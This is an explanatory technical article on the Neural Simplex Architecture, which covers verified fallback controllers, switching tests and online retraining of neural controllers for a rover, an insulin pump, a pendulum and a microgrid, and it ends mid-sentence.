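# Neural Simplex Architecture: a verified fallback and online retraining for neural controllers

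## How does a verified fallback controller keep a neural controller safe?

The Neural Simplex Architecture (NSA) lets a neural network control a physical system, such as a rover or an insulin pump, even though nobody has proved the network safe. A trusted monitor checks every action the network proposes. If an action would take the system too close to danger, a simple controller with a proof of safety takes over, and the network is retrained before it regains control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues proposed the design in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, which they posted in August 2019 and published at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in 2020. NSA is a form of runtime assurance, which monitors an unverified component in operation and overrides it when necessary instead of requiring a proof beforehand that the component is correct.

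The safety guarantee comes from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, whose designers wanted to replace control software in running factories. It depends only on the backup controller and the monitor.

### What the controller does, and why a proof is hard

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant's state is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For the rover that Phan and colleagues used as a test case, the list holds the position (two numbers), the heading, the speed and the readings of 32 distance sensors, 36 numbers altogether. At each time step the controller reads the state and sends the plant a control input, or action, which for the rover is a pair of accelerations. If sₜ is the state at time t and aₜ the action, a function f gives the next state:

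sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. In NSA the policy is a deep neural network, and it comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After each action the training algorithm receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well (when the rover is nearer its target, say). The algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

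Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weight of later rewards falls off. The algorithm typically estimates the state-value V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy, and the action-value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

A policy with a high expected return can still cause collisions, because expected return is an average. The policy may reach the target from nearly every starting point and still drive into an obstacle from a few. To verify the network, an engineer would have to show that it doesn't output an unsafe action in any state, and the states form a continuum. Even a coarse grid with ten values for each of the rover's 36 numbers has 10³⁶ points, and checking them all would leave the states between them unchecked. In *An adaptive, provable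 correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) describe formal verification of sophisticated controllers at design time as typically intractable.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) list further problems that arise in deployment, including inputs unlike the training data, malicious changes to the input that are too small for people to see, and hardware that delivers the network's output after widely varying delays. Mobility Engineering's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* reports on neural controllers with stability guarantees, but an engineer who has a good network without such a proof needs another way to make the system safe.

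### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial control software safely, with no connection to machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager kept it out of production because the last change to the control code had brought the whole process down. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, and upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

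Their answer was to keep a trusted controller standing by while the new one ran. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart has to keep balanced, and invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the control but not degrade it. A few years later, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors.

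A Simplex system has three parts. The advanced controller normally runs the plant and performs well, but is unverified. The baseline controller is simple and perhaps slow or clumsy, but is proven to keep the plant safe when starting from a known set of states. The decision module chooses which of the two controllers acts at each time step, and must also be correct. In NSA, the advanced controller is a neural network, which Phan and colleagues call the neural controller.

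Lui Sha named the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides on the article show that Sha already counted neural networks among the hard-to-verify technologies that belong on the high-performance side. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha explained the principle with a sorting program. Engineers who have verified a slow sorting routine but not a fast one can still use the fast one, provided that a verified wrapper prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, checks that its output is in order, and falls back on the slow routine if the answer is wrong or late. The result is correct whatever the fast routine does, and Sha notes that a human being could take the fast routine's place.

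A wrapper can check a sorted list before anyone uses it, but there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution was to treat a command as safe, even if its quality is unknown, as long as it leaves the plant in a state that the baseline controller can handle. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 with more than 25 years of service. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

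### The recoverable region and the switching test

Let U be the set of unsafe states, such as those where the rover touches an obstacle. A monitor that waited until the edge of U would switch too late. Foo compares this to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. The monitor has to switch while the baseline controller still has room to keep the system out of U, and how much room it needs depends on the plant and that controller.

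Let β be the baseline controller's rule, so that β(s) is its action in state s. Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region R as the largest set of states with two properties:

- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R;
- R and U have no state in common.

Under the baseline controller, then, a plant that starts in R stays in R, and nothing in R is unsafe. An action a is unrecoverable in state s if f(s, a) lies outside R, which means that a single time step would carry the plant out of the region. The forward switching condition, FSC(s, a), is the test that hands control to the baseline controller. It has to satisfy one requirement:

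if f(s, a) is not in R, then FSC(s, a) is true.

The implication runs one way only. The test may raise false alarms, which cost performance, but it may never miss an unrecoverable action.

Finding R takes substantial work. Sha used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls steadily while a given controller acts, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. The states where this function is below a chosen value form an ellipsoid that the plant cannot leave under that controller, and standard optimisation tools find the largest such ellipsoid that fits inside the operating limits. Maderbacher and colleagues instead compute the set of states that the baseline controller can reach and check that none of them is unsafe. Either method may find only part of R. The system remains safe because any set with the two properties will serve, but a smaller set means more switching. Ferreira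 (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, trained neural networks to estimate the region for a Simplex switching rule. This puts a learned component in the trusted part of the design, and Nesti and colleagues advise certifying such a network before using it in a monitor.

Given the region R, Phan and colleagues list three ways to compute the test. The crudest is to shrink R by the furthest that a control input could move the state in one time step, and to switch whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. This method ignores the proposed action, so it also stops harmless actions. If the plant is deterministic, the decision module can simulate the proposed action for one step and check whether the result is still in R. The third method, which suits a plant whose response is uncertain, is to compute every state the plant could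 reach within one step and switch if any is outside R.

### A worked example: the braking rover

The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s². Its baseline controller starts by braking as hard as it can. From speed v, the distance it needs to stop is v²/(2 × 1.6), which at full speed comes to 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m. Phan and colleagues also require it to stop at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle, and they add 0.01 m because part of an obstacle may stick out into the blind spot between two neighbouring sensors. A state is therefore recoverable if the smallest sensor reading is at least

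0.2 + v²/3.2 + 0.01 metres,

which at full speed is 0.41 m.

The decision module simulates the state one time step (0.1 s) ahead and applies this rule to it. Suppose the rover is heading straight for an obstacle at full speed. The module handles three proposals from the network as follows.

| Obstacle now | Proposed action | Obstacle after 0.1 s | Distance needed by then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
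| 0.50 m | hold 0.8 m/s | 0.42 m | 0.41 m | allow |
| 0.45 m | hold 0.8 m/s | 0.37 m | 0.41 m | refuse |
| 0.45 m | brake at 0.8 m/s² | 0.374 m | 0.372 m | allow |

At 0.45 m the rover is still in a recoverable state, but the module rejects the network's proposed action. Braking at half power from the same position passes the module's test by two millimetres. A test that only checked whether the rover was inside a shrunken region would reject half-power braking too. The rover covers 0.08 m per step at full speed, so the region's boundary would be at 0.49 m whatever action the network proposed.

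After the refusal, the baseline controller brakes at full power and the rover stops 0.25 m from the obstacle. The rover stays within the region as it brakes because its distance from the obstacle and the distance it needs shrink by the same amount. At 0.45 m, the rover has 4 cm more than the 0.41 m it needs. After one step of full braking, it is 0.378 m away, moving at 0.64 m/s, and needs 0.338 m, so the surplus is still 4 cm. Once the rover has stopped, the baseline controller picks a safe heading at random, turns the rover and drives on. It also runs the switching test on its own movements and brakes again whenever the condition becomes true.

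### Why the quality of the network does not matter

The safety argument is by induction over time steps. Assume the plant starts in R. Now suppose it is in R at time t, and consider which controller acts.

The neural controller's proposed action reaches the plant only if the switching condition is false for it, and the test must guarantee that such an action leads to a state in R. If the condition is true, the decision module discards the proposal within the same time step, and the plant receives β(sₜ) instead. The plant also receives β(sₜ) if the baseline controller was already in charge. By the definition of R, β(sₜ) leads to a state in R. So the plant is in R at time t + 1 in every case, and therefore at all later times. Since R contains no unsafe state, the plant never enters one.

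In this argument, the network only proposes actions, so safety doesn't depend on how it was trained, how large it is or how often it is wrong. In the same way, the pendulum stayed up whatever code the audience typed in. A network with random weights would be as safe as a good one, but it would be nearly useless because the rover would spend much of its time braking and turning. The argument does depend on the accuracy of f and the sensor readings, and on the proof that R has its two properties.

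A poor network thus reduces performance, and the older Simplex design has two weaknesses here that NSA is meant to fix. The first is that some versions don't automatically return control to the advanced controller after a switch. In the early papers that Phan and colleagues cite, the advanced controller stays off until a person turns it back on. Not every version works this way, although Phan and colleagues write that the baseline controller in traditional Simplex stays in control forever. Crenshaw (2008), *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes a simple rule that the decision module applies to the current state: use the complex controller's command if the plant is well inside the safe range, and the simple controller's otherwise. Control then returns as soon as the plant has recovered. Without such a rule, a rover that has once come too close to a rock must finish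 its trip under a controller that can avoid obstacles but cannot seek the target.

The other weakness is that Simplex doesn't correct the advanced controller after a mistake. It treats the controller as a black box, which is sensible when the controller may be any software from any supplier. But returning control is then of limited use, because the same network in the same state will output the same action and the decision module will reject it again. NSA therefore retrains the network while the baseline controller acts, and has a rule for handing control back.

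## How does the Neural Simplex Architecture return control and retrain the network?

While the baseline controller is in control, NSA's decision module checks a reverse switching condition, RSC(s), at each time step to determine whether to return control to the neural controller. The adaptation module retrains the network.

### The decision module's rule

In Phan and colleagues' design, the neural controller starts in control. At each later step t, the decision module chooses a controller based on which one acted at t − 1.

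| In charge at t − 1 | Test at time t | In charge at t |
|---|---|---|
| neural | FSC(sₜ, aₜ) is true for the network's action aₜ | baseline |
| neural | FSC(sₜ, aₜ) is false | neural |
| baseline | RSC(sₜ) is true | neural |
| baseline | RSC(sₜ) is false | baseline |

The chosen controller acts in the same time step. The module applies the forward test only if the network was already in control, so when it returns control to the network, it has run only the reverse test (the RSC). The network's first action after a return reaches the plant unchecked. The induction argument fails at that step unless the RSC itself rules out an unrecoverable action.

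Phan and colleagues require that whenever RSC(s) is true, FSC(s, a) is false for every action a. They also write that the choice of RSC does not affect safety, but this is correct only for conditions that meet the requirement. Suppose a designer makes the RSC true in every state, and the network always accelerates towards the obstacle. In the braking example, the baseline controller's first step takes the rover from 0.45 m to 0.378 m away and slows it to 0.64 m/s. The RSC is true, so the network takes over and accelerates back to 0.8 m/s. The rover is now 0.306 m away and needs 0.41 m, so it has left the recoverable region. The two controllers keep alternating, the rover covers 0.072 m in every step, and it hits the obstacle in the seventh step.

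The paper's stated requirement is stricter than necessary for safety, since only the network's next action can do harm. A designer could also run the forward test when returning control to the network, and the choice of RSC would then affect only performance.

### When to hand control back

The weakest safe condition for returning control to the network is that its next action passes the forward test. Under this condition, control might switch between the controllers at every other step, so Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions.

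One is to simulate the network driving the plant for T steps and return control only if no forward switch would occur. Let π be the network's policy with its current weights. The simulation starts from s′ₜ = sₜ and continues with s′ₖ₊₁ = f(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ)), and

RSC(sₜ) is true if FSC(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ)) is false for every k from t to t + T.

The check at k = t covers the action that the network will take on its return, so this condition is safe. The network may still make a mistake after the simulated period, but by then the forward test is running again. The artificial pancreas and the inverted pendulum both use T = 10. For the pendulum, the appendix words the condition as no "safety violations" within ten steps, which is too weak if read literally, because a state can be within the safety limits but outside the recoverable region. If the plant behaves randomly, a single simulated run is not enough,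 and Phan and colleagues suggest using a probabilistic model checker, which may be slow.

The simpler alternative is to return control when the plant is more than a distance ε from the switching boundary. The printed formula for this is

sup { d(sₜ, s′) : FSC(s′, π(s′)) is true } > ε,

where d measures the distance between states. The supremum here is the distance to the farthest state in which the network would trigger a forward switch. A rover right beside one rock would pass this test because of another rock across the field. The stated meaning needs the infimum, the distance to the nearest such state. The supremum stands in the preprint and also in the copy of the conference paper that Phan and colleagues posted.

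The mistake does not affect the rover experiment, which used a direct rule on the sensor readings. Control returns to the network only when the smallest reading is at least 0.08m + 0.41 metres, where m is a whole number the designer chooses, 0.08 metres is the furthest the rover can travel in one step, and 0.41 metres is the clearance it needs at full speed. With m = 5, the threshold is 0.81 metres. Even if the network then drives straight at an obstacle at full speed, the rover still has 0.41 metres of clearance after five steps, so no forward switch can occur at the moment of return or in the four steps after it.

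This rule stops the network from regaining control near obstacles even when it would have steered away from them. Simulation can return control sooner because it takes the network's behaviour into account. Phan and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier framework by Desai and colleagues, which returns control only if the plant will be safe for two time steps under any controller. The exact values of T and ε made little difference in Phan and colleagues' experiments. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) lists NSA among the methods that replace actions. According to that paper, designers of such monitors have mostly worked on the fallback and left the intervention as an on-off switch.

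### How the network learns while it is not driving

While the baseline controller runs the plant, the network keeps computing actions in shadow mode. The adaptation module simulates these actions, but the plant never receives them.

1. The network reads the plant's real state sₜ and proposes an action. The module adds some random noise to it, giving a.
2. The module simulates the plant for one step to find s′ = f(sₜ, a), the state that this action would have produced.
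3. It computes a reward r′. If FSC(sₜ, a) is true, r′ is a large negative number. Otherwise r′ measures performance.
4. It stores the sample (sₜ, a, s′, r′) in a pool and runs the reinforcement learning algorithm to update the network's weights.
5. The plant moves on under the baseline controller's action, and the next sample starts from the state it actually reaches.

The action that caused the switch goes into the pool too, so the network learns from its mistake without the plant suffering the result.

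The samples do not form a continuous trajectory, because each simulated step ends in a state that the plant does not enter. Phan and colleagues therefore use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions the current network did not choose. DDPG stores its samples in a replay buffer and can learn from them in any order.

For the rover, the reward is −20,000 for an unrecoverable action and 10,000 for reaching the target. Any other action earns −1 − 20D, where D is the distance to the target in metres. At 5 m, each step earns −101, so the penalty for one unrecoverable action is about the same as the total for 198 such steps. The penalty has to be large because ordinary steps also have negative rewards and an unrecoverable action ends the training trajectory. With a small penalty, the network could score better by failing early than by making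 a long trip.

Phan and colleagues tried several variants of the procedure. Learning was more stable when they started with the replay buffer from the original training, which for the rover holds a million samples, than with an empty one. Retraining can then begin at once, and new samples gradually replace the old ones. Adding exploration noise and collecting samples at every time step, including when the network is driving, also helped. They give no separate figures for these choices. The noise is never applied to the plant, where it would make the driving worse. The network's weights change only while the baseline controller acts, so they stay fixed from when the network passes the reverse test until the next forward switch.

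They decided against training the network to copy the baseline controller because a network that imitates a slow, cautious controller may become slow and cautious itself. In a later microgrid study, however, training on the baseline controller's actions worked about as well as shadow mode.

The simulated step also avoids a mismatch that can occur when a monitor overrides a network during training. If the algorithm stores the network's action with the result of the monitor's action, it attributes an outcome to an action that did not cause it. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimate on the action that the plant executed. NSA instead stores the network's action with the simulated result of that action, which is correct as long as the model f is.

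### Penalising or replacing unrecoverable actions

A monitor can keep a plant safe during training by replacing every unrecoverable action, but the designer still has to choose what data to train the network on when an action is replaced. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on an inverted pendulum. The first trains on the replacement action as if the network had chosen it, then continues the trajectory. The second trains on the network's own action with a penalty, then lets the baseline controller bring the trajectory to a safe end without training on the baseline controller's actions.

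The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the rod's angle and angular velocity. The control input is the cart's motor voltage, which ranges from −4.95 to 4.95 V. The cart must stay within 1 m of the centre and below 1 m/s, and the rod must stay within 15° of upright. The baseline controller sets the voltage to a fixed weighted sum of the four state variables. Its recoverable region is an ellipsoid of the kind that Sha used. If the cart is at rest in the centre and the rod is not turning, the region extends to a tilt of 9.8°.

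The reward for each step is 10 − 10v² − (1 − cos θ), where v is the cart's velocity and θ the rod's angle after the action. An unrecoverable action earns 0, so the penalty in this experiment is mainly losing the reward the rest of the trajectory would have earned.

Phan and colleagues trained networks for one million time steps with DDPG and with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). TRPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from actions the current network chose. They then tested each network alone from the same 1,000 random starting states, ending each trajectory at the first unrecoverable action or after 500 steps.

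| Algorithm | Training method | Failed trajectories | Average length (steps) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | replace | 1,000 | 15.15 | 112.53 |
| TRPO | penalise | 0 | 500 | 4,603.97 |
| DDPG | replace | 1,000 | 14.56 | 61.52 |
| DDPG | penalise | 0 | 500 | 4,596.04 |

A further run replaced unrecoverable actions with random recoverable ones instead of the baseline controller's, and every trajectory failed again. The figures for that run contain an error. They give TRPO an average return of 183.36 over an average of 1.93 steps, but at a reward of at most 10 per step, the return could not exceed 19.3. Swapping the two algorithms' trajectory lengths does not resolve this, since 183.36 over 14 steps is still 13.1 per step. The same numbers appear in the copy of the conference paper by Phan and colleagues. Their summary reports a 25- to 775-fold improvement in return, and both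 ends of that range come from this run. The figures in the table above are consistent with the reward and give a 41- to 75-fold improvement.

Training on replacement actions gives the algorithm no evidence about the actions that the monitor rejected, so the network doesn't learn to avoid them. The reward probably made this worse. At the 15° limit, 1 − cos θ is only 0.034, so tilting the rod barely lowers the reward while the baseline controller can still stop it from falling. Under the penalty method, by contrast, letting the rod tilt too far ends the trajectory.

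The paper describes only one training run for each combination. The two methods also differ in which action the algorithm learns from and in whether the trajectory continues, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Later tests of the same choice

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, separated these differences. They trained 880 networks, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each network with the monitor on and off. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is on-policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy. The tasks were a pendulum without a cart and spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions.

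The table gives the results for PPO. The highest possible return on the pendulum is 1,000. The docking figures come from training runs with a monitor that switches to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe region. They show how often the network docked successfully with the monitor off.

| Training set-up | Pendulum return, monitor on / off | 2D docking | 3D docking |
|---|---|---|---|
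| No monitor, no penalty | 988 / 987 | 47% | 23% |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | not run | 68% | 89% |
| Monitor, network's own action, no penalty | 988 / 988 | 83% | 55% |
| Monitor, network's own action, penalty | 988 / 988 | 89% | 93% |
| Monitor, corrected action | 851 / 307 | 0% | 0% |

Training on corrected actions severely hurt PPO's performance, in line with the earlier TRPO result. On-policy algorithms adjust the network as if it had chosen every action in the samples, but the monitor had chosen some of them. The pendulum result has a weakness, because PPO ran with a discount factor of 0 and so optimized only the immediate reward. In the docking tasks, where the factor was 0.99, training on corrected actions did even worse.

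The penalty improved safety more than the success rates suggest. In two-dimensional docking with the monitor off, networks trained without a penalty broke the safety limits for an average of 155 time steps per run, compared with 1.2 for networks trained with one. But the penalty did not always make the network independent of the monitor. When the monitor instead simulated the backup controller to decide whether to intervene, networks trained with a penalty docked in 73% of runs with the monitor on and 46% with it off.

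SAC does not fit the pattern. Trained on corrected actions, it scored 985 on the pendulum both with and without the monitor, whereas DDPG, also off-policy, had failed every time in the earlier experiment. The different rewards in the two pendulum tasks may explain this. Hamilton and colleagues subtract the square of the rod's angle from the reward, so the network has a reason to keep the rod upright whether or not a monitor intervenes. Even SAC networks trained without a monitor or penalty needed only 0.3 interventions per run. The docking results are inconclusive because, in the runs with the precomputed region, SAC docked at most 6% of the time in any set-up.

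Hamilton and colleagues describe NSA as a further set-up but leave running it to future work. Unlike the original, their description adds the backup controller's action to the training data as a second sample, which Phan and colleagues say they never do.

A benchmark from the same year supports the use of penalties. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested ways of enforcing safety on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor with five learning algorithms. Replacing unsafe actions before they reached the plant worked best on average, and penalising the network for each intervention also improved training. They expect learning from the replacement action to suit off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones.

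### Why a penalty can work, and how large it should be

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, analysed a scheme close to the one that NSA uses for its initial training. When their monitor intervenes, a backup policy takes the plant to safety, but for the learning algorithm the episode ends with a negative reward R. They proved that a policy with the best possible return in this modified problem never triggers the monitor, provided that wherever the monitor rejects an action, it accepts some other action in the same state. Without such an alternative, the best policy may still trigger the monitor, because the rewards it collects beforehand can outweigh the penalty.

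NSA normally meets this condition if its forward test simulates the proposed action. In a recoverable state, the baseline controller's action is recoverable, so at least one action passes the test and is available to the network, provided the network can produce it. The cruder test based on a shrunken region does not meet the condition, because outside that region it rejects every action, including full braking.

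No training run is certain to find the best policy, so Wagener and colleagues also bound the damage when the return falls short of the best by ε. Without the monitor, the policy's discounted probability of entering an unsafe state is at most

(the same probability with the monitor) + ε/|R|.

A larger penalty makes this bound tighter, but it can cost performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's return may fall short of that of any chosen comparison policy by up to

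(|R| + 1/(1 − γ)) × P + ε,

where P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger the monitor. The loss is therefore small if good driving rarely needs an intervention. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a network together with a learned safety filter, reports a similar trade-off in practice: cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter made the system less safe, while doubling it left safety unchanged and slightly lowered the return.

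Hamilton and colleagues concluded that on-policy learning gains more from a monitor than off-policy learning does. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, found the opposite on a task in which the network chooses both a control input and how long to wait before the next one. With a penalty of 100 for each override, an off-policy algorithm controlling a pendulum learned to wait 0.397 s on average. PPO, which is on-policy, reached about 0.09 s at best and in some runs kept triggering the monitor. They suggest that algorithms with a replay buffer make better use of rare, heavy penalties because they can learn from the same sample many times. NSA also relies on off-policy learning.

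Other results show that a network can learn well with a monitor in the loop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter sped up the training of a drifting car and had to correct it less as training went on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter does not lower final performance if the filter is permissive enough, and its experiments agree. These results don't contradict the pendulum experiment of Phan and colleagues, because that experiment trained networks on the replacement actions and then tested them without a monitor. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee in such training covers the filtered action, so the filter has to stay in place afterwards. NSA always keeps its monitor, so a network's dependence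 on it reduces only performance, not safety.

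## What did the case studies find?

Phan and colleagues retrained neural controllers for a rover, an artificial pancreas and an inverted pendulum. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) did the same for a small power grid in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. All four systems were computer simulations. Smolka and Stoller worked on both papers.

The first three studies used the same procedure. Phan and colleagues ran the full architecture, including retraining, from thousands of random starting states. They then compared the original and retrained networks without the baseline controller, using the same 1,000 starting states for both and ending a run at the first action that met the forward switching condition. The results therefore measure how well each network learned to operate without the fallback.

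### The rover

The simulated rover is a disc 20 cm across, with 32 distance sensors spaced evenly around its edge, each with a range of 2 m. The rover starts at a random point in a 10 m by 10 m square and has to reach a target at the centre without hitting any of 12 round obstacles, which stay in the same places throughout training and testing.

Phan and colleagues first trained the network for 5 million time steps, then ran it inside NSA from 10,000 starting points. A forward switch occurred in 456 of these runs. The baseline controller drove for a total of 70,974 steps, with one retraining update per step, or an average of 156 steps (almost 16 seconds) per run with a switch. Runs by the network alone lasted 139 steps on average, so a switch could add as much time as a whole trip.

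The table gives the results on the 1,000 test starts. A run timed out if it lasted 500 steps without reaching the target or triggering the switching condition.

| Network | Triggered a switch | Timed out | Reached target | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
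| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |
| After 71,000 more ordinary training steps | 108 | 224 | 668 | −12,448 |
| After 1 million more ordinary training steps | 108 | 78 | 814 | −9,485 |
| After 3 million more ordinary training steps | 78 | 43 | 879 | −3,320 |

Retraining cut the triggers from 100 to 8 and raised the number of targets reached from 865 to 970. Phan and colleagues write that performance rose with the number of updates, but the average return was worse after 20,000 updates than before retraining. Each trigger loses 20,000 points and each target gains 10,000, so the changes in those two counts should have raised the average by 490. It fell by 831, so the penalties for ordinary steps must have grown by about 1,320 per run. More runs were timing out, and a run that times out incurs those penalties for all 500 steps. The network apparently learned to avoid obstacles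 better before it got better at finding the target.

The 71,000 retraining updates achieved much more than three million further steps of ordinary training. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, because ordinary training starts from random states, whereas retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes.

The number of updates exaggerates the difference between retraining and ordinary training, because the adaptation module also stored samples while the network was in control. At roughly 140 steps per run, 10,000 runs would supply about 1.4 million new samples, enough to replace the whole pool of one million. By this estimate, retraining made only a fortieth as many updates as the longest ordinary training but used about half as much new data.

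The ordinary training results also show how unstable the learning algorithm can be. After the first 71,000 extra steps, the network reached 197 fewer targets than before, a bigger change than the gain of 105 from retraining. Phan and colleagues do not say whether this training kept the old sample pool, and an empty pool might explain the drop. They describe only one retraining run, so they may have stopped at a lucky moment. However, the number of triggers fell at each of the three checkpoints.

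Since the obstacles never moved, the test shows improvement on a course the network had already encountered. That is a reasonable test for a robot that works on a single site. For other sites, the only evidence is a video of the network before retraining, in which it usually reaches the target on random obstacle fields but sometimes overshoots it. Phan and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred, or how the retrained network performed on those fields.

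### The artificial pancreas and the pendulum

An artificial pancreas is an automatic insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The simulated patient has three state variables: G, the blood glucose level minus a reference of 7.8 mmol/L; I, the concentration of insulin in the blood; and x, the amount of insulin under the skin. The controller chooses the pump rate u. The model is linear:

dG/dt = −p₁G − p₂I + p₃

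dI/dt = −kₑI + (kₐ/V)x

dx/dt = −kₐx + u

The other letters are positive constants that differ between patients. Insulin from the pump collects under the skin, passes into the blood and then lowers glucose, so an overdose takes effect only after a delay. The model leaves out meals and covers only the background insulin a patient needs between them.

The baseline controller turns the insulin pump off, because no controller can remove insulin from the body. A state is recoverable if glucose will never fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The decision module checks this by simulating the patient until glucose starts to rise again. Phan and colleagues give the safe range as 4 to 11 mmol/L, but their test doesn't check the upper limit, so the guarantee covers only low blood sugar, which they treat as the more serious danger. High blood sugar, which the baseline controller tends to cause, only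 lowers the reward.

They deliberately under-trained this network, stopping after 107,000 steps. They argue that poor controllers can arise in practice when the constants used in training do not fit the patient. They also under-trained the pendulum network, stopping after 500,000 steps, because many learning algorithms can already solve that problem. The plant and its baseline controller were the same ones they used to compare training methods.

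| | Pancreas, before | Pancreas, after | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 976 | 0 |
| Average length (steps) | 217 | 500 | 203 | 500 |
| Average return | 824 | 2,402 | 1,711 | 4,547 |
| Return per step | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

Retraining eliminated all failures in both case studies. Returns rose 2.9-fold and 2.7-fold, mostly because runs no longer ended early. Return per step rose by 26% for the artificial pancreas and 8% for the pendulum.

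The pancreas figures are inconsistent. Of the first 400 runs inside NSA, 250 had a forward switch, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. Each switch gives the baseline controller at least one step, which produces at least one update, so there should have been at least 250 updates. The paper reports 61. Either one of the counts is wrong or the module followed a different rule in this experiment. The failures stopped, but the reported 61 updates are not good evidence of how little retraining was necessary.

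For the pendulum, 28 of 2,000 runs had a forward switch, and the baseline controller acted for 4,477 steps, with one update per step. Only one switch occurred in the last 1,000 runs. The original network failed from 976 of the 1,000 test starts, so if the training starts were similar, nearly all of the 28 switches, and therefore most of the repair, must have come in the first few dozen runs.

Both networks failed almost everywhere before retraining, which suggests a general fault that a modest correction could fix. More ordinary training might also have fixed it, but Phan and colleagues compared retraining with further ordinary training only for the rover. Their earlier pendulum experiment produced networks with no failures after a million steps of penalised training. The rover is the harder test because its network had already trained for 5 million steps and failed from only a tenth of the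 starts.

### Comparisons the first study left out

Phan and colleagues' tables describe only the network by itself. To show what NSA adds to a working system, they would also need results for the baseline controller alone, for NSA with retraining turned off, and for the complete design. They filmed the rover with retraining off, but selected the runs in which a switch occurred. The missing baseline results are probably not important for the rover, because its baseline controller picks random headings and will seldom find a target. The pendulum's baseline controller, however, already keeps the rod upright. Phan and colleagues expected the network to move the cart less, but they give no distances for either controller.

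Phan and colleagues also report no repeated training runs with different random seeds. Testing each finished network from 1,000 starts measures its performance fairly precisely, but does not show how much the result would vary if they trained again. Hamilton and colleagues, by comparison, used ten seeds per set-up. Phan and colleagues left statistical bounds on the improvement to future work.

### A switching test for a microgrid

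The microgrid study directly compares the neural network with its baseline controller. A microgrid is a small network of power sources and users that can run connected to the main grid or by itself. Damare and colleagues tested controllers that had to keep the voltage from a set of solar panels within 3% of 480 V. They used three configurations: solar panels connected to the main grid, solar panels with a diesel generator off the grid, and the same off-grid setup with a battery added. The baseline was a droop controller, a standard type that adjusts voltage as power changes. Each control step lasted 3.2 milliseconds.

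In 100 runs per configuration, the baseline controller took 102 to 116 milliseconds on average to bring the voltage to within 1 V of its target. The unverified network took 68 to 81 milliseconds and then kept the voltage about four times closer to the target.

Damare and colleagues also replaced the one-step simulation in the forward test with a formula. It starts from a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state x that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies

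dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

under the baseline controller. Here σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A plant that starts with h above zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state under the baseline controller, and every state with h > 0 is recoverable. To find h, they started with the ellipsoid of a Lyapunov function, as Sha had done, and used an optimisation program to expand it into a larger region of a different shape.

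The forward test has to predict h one time step ahead if the plant receives the network's action u. Earlier barrier-based designs computed every state the plant could reach in that time, which is slow. Damare and colleagues used a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's future value from its present value and its rates of change. With η for the length of a step and h⁽ⁱ⁾ for the i-th time derivative of h under action u, the prediction is

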